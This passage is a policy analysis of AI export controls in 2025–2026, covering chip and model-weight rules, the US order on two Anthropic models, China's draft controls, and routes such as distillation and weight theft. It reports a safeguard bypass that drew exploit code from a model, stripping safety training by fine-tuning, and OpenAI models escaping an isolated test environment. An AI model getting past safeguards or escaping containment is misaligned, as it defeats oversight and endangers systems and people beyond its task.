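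Critics think the controls sped up China's search for substitutes. They can point to Huawei's growing sales and to DeepSeek's engineering to get more out of limited hardware. They assume that Chinese companies would otherwise have kept buying Nvidia's chips, leaving Huawei with few customers and little money for development. That is plausible, since Nvidia's chips are better and most AI programmers already know its software. But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend processor for training in 2019, so China would have developed some of these substitutes without the 2022 rules.

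The evidence that the controls limited China's computing power is stronger than the evidence that they held back its best models. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of America's compute, partly because methods spread and algorithms improved. They have fewer chips left for experiments and serving customers, a disadvantage that the usual tests do not measure. A reasonable guess is that the controls account for several months of the current gap, but not all of it.

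The two views also partly concern different periods. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap to widen in the near term, and that switching to domestic chips could later make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. The critics would be right about the overall effect only if Chinese chips improved enough, and soon enough, to outweigh the years in which Chinese developers had too few good ones. That will not happen before 2030 if Epoch's projections are correct.

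## Government orders restricting AI models

Limits on chips make new models harder to train but do not affect models that already exist. The United States has twice tried to control models themselves, and China proposed similar controls in October 2026. The US government dropped its first rule before companies had to comply. Its second attempt, an order covering two Anthropic models, applied only to foreigners but led Anthropic to cut off all users worldwide. China's draft mostly concerns models not yet released.

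| | US rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Weights and core technology of models above any of three thresholds |
| Use through an online service | Allowed | Licence required | Exempt |
| Published weights | Exempt | None, since both models were closed | Exempt if already public |
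| Form | Published regulation | Private letter | Published draft |
| Outcome | Enforcement dropped in May 2025 | Lifted on 30 June | Consultation ran until 15 November |

### The January 2025 rule on weights

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It dealt mainly with chips but was also the first American export control on model weights. According to Mondaq, a legal information site, the framework covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning.

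Researchers usually estimate the number of operations like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, in effect, the weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per weight, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Training a model with a trillion parameters on twenty trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the limit. The developer of such a model would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, unless it had published them for anyone to download. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) gives the practical reason for this exemption, which is that nobody can contain the spread of weights after publication.

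The limit also rose with the strongest published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer have needed a licence. The published model did not have to be American, so a foreign developer could in principle have loosened the American controls by releasing a large enough model.

Exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, and officials would normally have refused one for countries outside a group of eighteen close allies. But companies based in those allied countries could receive weights without a licence. They could also store them in data centres elsewhere, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, if the data centres met security standards. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad on chips subject to American export law.

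The AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict ordinary use. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), approved data centres abroad could still offer models through an API, and American and allied companies could let their regular foreign employees work with controlled weights.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Officials were told not to enforce the rule, but it stayed in the regulations. The National Law Review found it still there in July 2026, when the Commerce Department was planning a replacement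 that would formally rescind it. While the rule remained in the regulations, the department could have revived the control on model weights simply by enforcing it.

When the bureau wrote the rule, it believed that no existing model met the criteria, and enforcement never began. The episode therefore provides no evidence about whether controls on weights can slow a rival.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

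Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model.

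Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and found that they could do the same.

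Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). But the government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government found anything worse than the flaw described in the Amazon report.

The order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An online service can usually guess what country a customer is in, but not the customer's nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski add that companies using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic rather than the platforms.

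Mythos, the more dangerous model, returned first. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos, including for foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. The exemption was practical because it covered a short list of known organisations, whereas Fable was open to the public. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

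By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. In July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions. Because the licence requirement was gone, this limit now depended on Anthropic's arrangements with the government.

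### Legal objections to the order

The Commerce Department cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence for exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lawyers doubted that these powers were broad enough to support the order. The second power concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. The legal test for technology depends on which item the technology is required for, but the letter did not name an item. The letter also treated remote use as an export, which contradicted the bureau's earlier opinions.

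The department often sends private letters of this kind, especially about chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says this one was unprecedented in its breadth. Kessler told Congress that, unlike decisions on licence applications, such letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This helps explain how the government could act so fast, but it also meant fewer officials had to check the decision.

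The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide, as happened in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case.

The order may still influence other developers. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary scheme under which companies could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". On 26 June another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI reportedly let the government approve certain customers.

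### Export law and a model's answers

A government could also try to control particular answers instead of a whole model. American law may already require this, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The rules on weapons and dual-use technology cover information needed to design or produce listed items, so a drawing of a missile guidance system is subject to the same controls whether it comes from an engineer or a chatbot.

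The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the article, tested models from four leading American developers with help from an expert on arms export rules. Every model produced information that would probably need a licence in at least one category of weapon. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around safeguards. But they did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test is weak evidence that the models would help a weapons maker.

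For a closed model, the institute thinks the legal exporter is the company that runs it, since the company decides who gets access. That company could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model. Much of what a model writes is already public and therefore exempt. But the exemption may not apply when the model combines scattered facts into something new, and a private reply to one user does not count as publication.

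Complying would be very difficult. An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document requires a licence, and the answer depends on who receives it. The same text might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, require one for a South African in the United States, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. A chatbot has to answer in seconds and often cannot verify who is asking. The institute therefore recommends stricter rules for the most sensitive subjects and more flexibility elsewhere, taking account of what foreign models can already do. This approach would disrupt users much less than the June order did, but it would let through dangerous answers that the filters failed to recognise.

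### China's draft of October 2026

China's leading developers publish their model weights, so its government faced the opposite problem from Washington's. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export restrictions. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that 23 of them concern AI. Under the proposal, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, but the restrictions would cover the weights and private technology such as source code and training methods.

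ChinaTalk (2026) explains that a model would need to meet only one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four recent Chinese models did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations. The ranking could be for overall performance, but also for a particular skill, safety, training efficiency or how much people use it.

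The second test matters because many Chinese models use only a small part of their network for each token. Suppose a model with two trillion parameters uses 50 billion at a time and is trained on 40 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count towards the estimate of training compute, so the estimate is 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about an eighth of the first threshold, although the model is twice the size of the one in the American example. A developer could still avoid the second test by making its next model slightly smaller. The third test is harder to plan for, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

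The ministries also started an interim registration system at once, which they had not done with earlier additions to the list. Companies must register before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad, or transfer control of one to a foreign owner. The rule on transfers of control would apply to deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities forced the companies to undo that deal after a security review.

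It is less clear whether posting weights online counts as an export. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said open-source technology would get immediate clearance once the developer had filed. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear how this would work. If clearance really is automatic, the draft will do little to stop open releases, but it will give Beijing a procedure it could later use to block them. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke similarly reads the draft as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models but is not doing so now.

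The consultation ran until 15 November, and registration continues until a revised list takes effect. Under the draft, models whose weights are already public would stay exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

### The case for cutting off access

Supporters of orders like the one in June can point out that they take effect quickly and are easy to reverse. If someone finds a way to make a popular closed model write cyberattacks, the government can have the model switched off the same day and restored once it is fixed. Governments cannot do this with a model that people have already downloaded.

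Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) oppose such controls in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, but they accept that a model with strong hacking abilities and broken safeguards could give an attacker real advantages against banks and infrastructure. The best closed models had abilities that were hard to get elsewhere. In a test published in July, they took full control of a browser component in about 20 of 41 attempts on average, while Kimi K3 never did. But Anthropic says the Amazon technique did not unlock such abilities.

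An order also works only if it keeps out the people it is meant to stop. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a state-sponsored group had already used ordinary access to Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations in 2025. An order can cut off an honest foreign hospital while a hostile agency gets through by hiding its identity. Switching the model off for everyone avoids this problem, but only while the government is willing to deprive its own citizens of it too.

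Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends restricting access to running models as one of several layers of control, arguing that people will find a way around any single layer. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the directive lacked a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have narrow flaws.

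### Objections from allies and economists

President Emmanuel Macron of France raised the allies' main objection at a G7 lunch in June, with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI present. He warned that if the United States could switch off AI overnight, it would harm the economies that relied on American models and the companies that sold them. Allies had also criticised the 2025 rule, which put many of them in a lower tier, but they could read that rule and comment on it, while the June order came without notice or published criteria.

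Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying access drives customers to Chinese models. They note that Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. They also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where Chinese models' share of use rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026.

This evidence shows that customers had alternatives, but not that the order caused them to switch. Z.ai must have trained its model well before 12 June, so the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of the release. Nearly all of the rise on OpenRouter also came before then, and low prices are a likelier cause. American companies may have lost few customers immediately from an outage of less than three weeks. The greater damage could come when governments and large companies choose suppliers for the next several years.

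Graylin and Rosenwasser also think a ban on foreigners would lock most AI engineers in America out of the models they build, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. That overstates the effect, since some of those people are now American citizens. But the ban would still have been a serious problem if the government had not exempted Anthropic's employees after two weeks.

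### GPS and Galileo

Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to frontier AI with satellite navigation, where American control of GPS led Europe, China and Russia to build or revive their own systems (Galileo, BeiDou and GLONASS). Until 2000 the United States also deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. Europe went ahead despite decades of alliance with the United States, because no promise of access could be completely believable. Woodward and Rogoyski think such promises are even less believable for AI, because the models belong to private companies that have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to the government.

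Fear of being denied access was one motive for building these systems, but armed forces wanted navigation under their own control in any case, and governments wanted business for their space industries. Still, the comparison suggests that the mere possibility of a cut-off can lead even friendly countries to pay for a substitute.

But most countries could not respond to AI controls in the same way. A navigation satellite works for years and does not have to outperform the American ones to be useful. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, a country that spent $100 million on a frontier training run would need about $8 billion for one five years later. Woodward and Rogoyski find no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to developing frontier models independently.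 About 70% of the national AI projects in one index had a foreign partner, usually American.

Many governments have adapted Chinese open models instead. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its national model to Qwen. This protects them from an American shutdown but leaves them dependent on Chinese developers for newer versions. Woodward and Rogoyski note that analysts at the Peterson Institute for International Economics had warned of this risk by July. Beijing published its draft in October.

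Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to keep their own copies of the open models they use, rather than assume they can always download them again. Neither Washington nor Beijing could switch those copies off. They estimate that the computers needed to run such models for sensitive government work would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is far cheaper than competing at the frontier.

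## How AI capabilities spread despite restrictions

When a government restricts an AI model, similar abilities can still reach other countries in four ways. Developers elsewhere can release comparable models openly, rivals can train their own models on a closed model's answers (distillation), thieves can copy its weights, and researchers can work out the same methods independently. Open release has spread AI most widely so far. American companies made distillation harder in 2026, which seems to have delayed at least one Chinese model.

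| Route | What spreads | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The complete weights | The developer or its government deciding not to publish |
| Distillation | Some of a model's skills | Checks on customers, hidden reasoning and detection of suspicious traffic |
| Theft or leak | The complete weights, or secret methods | Better security at the developer |
| Independent rediscovery | Methods, and similar abilities after a new training run | Limits on chips |

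### Use of Chinese open models

*The ATOM Report* (2026) found that the open models it tracked had been downloaded 2.04 billion times by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Many of these downloads were probably repeated or automated, so there were far fewer users. The models that people choose to adapt are a better sign of influence. The share of new adaptations built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

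Scientists use them too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of that year's research papers using a single model family used an open-weight one, and that Chinese families made up 60.5% of this use. Google's open model Gemma appeared in 1.9% of the papers and OpenAI's in 0.7%.

American businesses have adopted Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. In August 2026, 60% of American requests on the routing service OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models, so they may care more about price than most companies do. On the other hand, its figures leave out companies that run open models on their own computers.

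The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) investigated three American companies that used Chinese AI models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Anysphere built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

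A government can discourage use at home, as the United States did in October when it banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, but such a ban doesn't affect copies in other countries. Websites that host models can also delete them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers deletion a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a determined one can get a copy from someone else.

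Developers could also stop publishing their models. The House committees found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing's October draft could eventually restrict the largest models. Either change would affect future models more than the ones people already have.

### The Kimi K3 test and its successor

Security officials worry most about open release when a model can help with cyberattacks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, evaluated its hacking ability.

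ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running its own code. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks. But K3 never reached the final stage, which the best closed models reached on about half the flaws.

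The testers also gave K3 access to a simulated company network and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded six and seven times.

Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate can be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. At 10%, twenty independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and failed attempts on a real network might set off alarms.

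The test also overstates how much an ordinary attacker would gain from a closed model. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so for someone without special access, it could be more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

Newer models soon overtook K3. In September an American developer reported that the latest open-weight model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the House committees, the US standards institute NIST called Z.ai's model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks.

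Users can remove an open model's remaining safeguards. The committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars of compute, but it can be much lower. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, but the researchers used a service that let customers train it further. Closed models can therefore have the same weakness, though their developers can withdraw the service.

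### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely. If an answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the student's error is

error = −Σ ln p(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gave to each token that the teacher wrote. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the error, while one to which it gave a 90% chance adds only 0.1. Training lowers the total, so the student gradually learns to write what the teacher would have written.

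Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies object when rivals distil their models secretly and against their terms of service. Rivals especially want the original model's reasoning, because a model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. Some developers therefore show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

Distillation cannot replace most of a model's training. Anthropic says Alibaba had 151 million exchanges with its Claude models over three months. If each exchange contained a thousand tokens, the total would be about 0.15 trillion tokens, less than 1% of the twenty trillion that a developer might use to train a large model. A model trained this way still has to learn language and general knowledge first, which takes most of the compute. Distillation helps more with post-training, the later stage in which developers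 improve skills such as programming and multi-step reasoning.

The student model may not copy the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports the company's own finding that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to the student's better general reasoning, which is useful for nearly any task.

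### Fake accounts and Singapore subsidiaries

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese developers got around this restriction through resellers that open large numbers of accounts under false identities. In February the company reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, and that one reseller had run more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

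The numbers Anthropic reported in September were much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
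| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Not every exchange became training data, since Z.ai used many of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Anthropic has an interest in stressing the problem because it competes with these companies and wants stricter controls, but it is also the only party that can see its own traffic.

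Defense One (2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies called this practice, known as distillation, the core of the companies' development strategy.

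Moonshot denies that K3's improvements came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design, according to VOA. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusations and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The claim that Moonshot used a lot of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train K3 is uncertain. Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days when K3 came out, because Anthropic shut it off for most of June. Its answers could have affected only the last part of K3's training. Moonshot may have learned much more from older Claude models.

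Some Chinese companies also have legal access to American models. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with suspected links to the Chinese military, but export law did not stop the sales. Google allows such customers if they follow its rules, which include a ban on distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its rules. In June it suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation.

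Export law is poorly suited to the problem because sending a model questions does not export it, as Kevin Wolf, a former head of American export controls, told Fortune (2026). American companies also disagree about how much to restrict distillation. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter defending it as a normal technique and asking for narrower action against unauthorised copying. Meta then released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and said it had used distillation to train it.

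### Blocking distillation

Banning accounts one at a time does little, because resellers can open more. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to another group. The company now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them, and requires some suspicious customers to prove their identity. It has also made Claude's reasoning harder to extract.

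These measures seem to have protected some models. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. Z.ai's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic detected no such attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the public.

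The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is the best evidence so far that blocking can slow a developer, though an unnamed source attributed only part of the delay to blocking. According to The Business Times, Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, and the new limits on renting chips could delay it until 2027. On 23 November, Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model.

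Moonshot started distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). This suggests that blocking distillation works only as well as the least protected frontier model allows, because rivals can learn from that model instead. Nobody can block distillation from an open-weight model, because rivals can run it on their own machines.

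Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argued in April that distilled models might not keep their abilities over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A trained model keeps what it learned, but its developer may struggle to improve the next one without new answers from another model to copy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation will affect interim updates first, because they depend on post-training. He expects limits on rented chips to matter more for new flagship models.

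### Leaked and stolen weights

The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023. In February, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not recover the files.

Volunteers soon got the smallest version running on laptops. Researchers at Stanford University then trained it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, a technique called distillation. For less than $600, they got a chatbot called Alpaca that followed instructions fairly well. Neither the leaked weights nor distillation alone would have produced it so cheaply. The leak became much less important in July 2023, when Meta openly published a better model.

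LLaMA was easy to leak because Meta had sent it to many people outside the company. A closed model is better protected, but perhaps not well enough to keep out a state. In 2024, researchers at RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and concluded that protecting them from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. When Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025, it said the new standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

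By 2026 AI had made both attack and defence easier. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Defenders can use such a model to fix their own software, but they have to fix the flaws before an attacker with a similar model finds them.

Developers' own safeguards can also fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment the company believed was isolated and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, another company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor isolation and the decision to reduce the models' safeguards. The incident shows that a leading developer can be wrong about how well it has isolated part of its network, although it did not involve stolen weights.

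Outsiders cannot tell how common theft is. A company may not notice that someone has copied its weights, and neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it. Thieves can steal methods as well as weights. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Stolen methods are less immediately useful than weights, because someone still has to train a model with them, but they can also help with later models.

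### Falling compute needs

A rival can reach the same level later without copying, by working out the methods and training its own model. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI previewed a model trained to reason at length but did not publish the full method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable open-weight model, and described its training. American agencies say that DeepSeek also used distilled data for R1, so DeepSeek probably relied on both copying and independent work.

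Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the time *t* until a training run needs a tenth as much compute is

3ᵗ = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could therefore take 10²⁵ about 2.1 years from now and 10²⁴ about 4.2 years from now. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 1,000 could perform 10²⁵ in the same time. At $25,000 per chip, the cost of the chips would fall from $250 million to $25 million.

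These dates are uncertain. Epoch's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold fall would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. Its data ended in 2023, and progress may have sped up since. But any legal limit based on a fixed number of operations, such as 10²⁶, will miss more and more models as capable as those it originally covered.

Running a trained model is getting cheaper too. Gomes cites Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. In August 2025 Epoch found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run open models as good as the best frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. That comparison used standard tests, which may overstate the abilities of small models because developers often tune them for such tests.

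The largest open models still need far more than a gaming card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights fill the memory of 35 H100s at one byte per parameter. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion, which would fit on ten. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, that level of performance now needs roughly three-quarters less hardware, though ten H100s still cost about $250,000.

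### The leaders' continuing advantage

More efficient training methods alone do not let followers catch up, because leaders can use them too. Suppose a leader can use 10²⁶ operations to train a model and a follower can use 10²⁵. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the follower can match the leader's old model after 2.1 years. But if the leader still uses 10²⁶ operations, it can by then train a model that would once have taken 10²⁷, so it keeps its tenfold advantage in compute.

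The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the time between them. If both sides' effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the leader has *R* times as much, the follower will reach the leader's present level after

lag = ln R / ln g years

The United States has received about 7.2 times as much new AI compute as China since 2022. If methods improve threefold a year and spending on frontier training grows 2.4-fold, *g* is also 7.2 (3 × 2.4), so the lag is one year. Accounting for cheaper chips would shorten it. The average gap between the best American and Chinese models has been about seven months, so distillation and published research may have saved Chinese developers some time. The estimate is too rough to show how much, because a country's total compute does not determine the size of its largest training run.

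Leading countries can also use their models more widely. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Most other countries can download a strong model, but without more computing power they would struggle to use it across their whole economy.

This advantage matters less if the concern is a particular attack, because an attacker doesn't need the best model. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. DeepSeek's models were behind the best American models at the time.

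Attacks are also becoming cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. An attempt with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19 but made less progress.

AISI treats the four-to-seven-month gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses using the best closed models. A large software company can find and fix many weaknesses in that time, but a hospital or small bank may take longer just to install the fixes.
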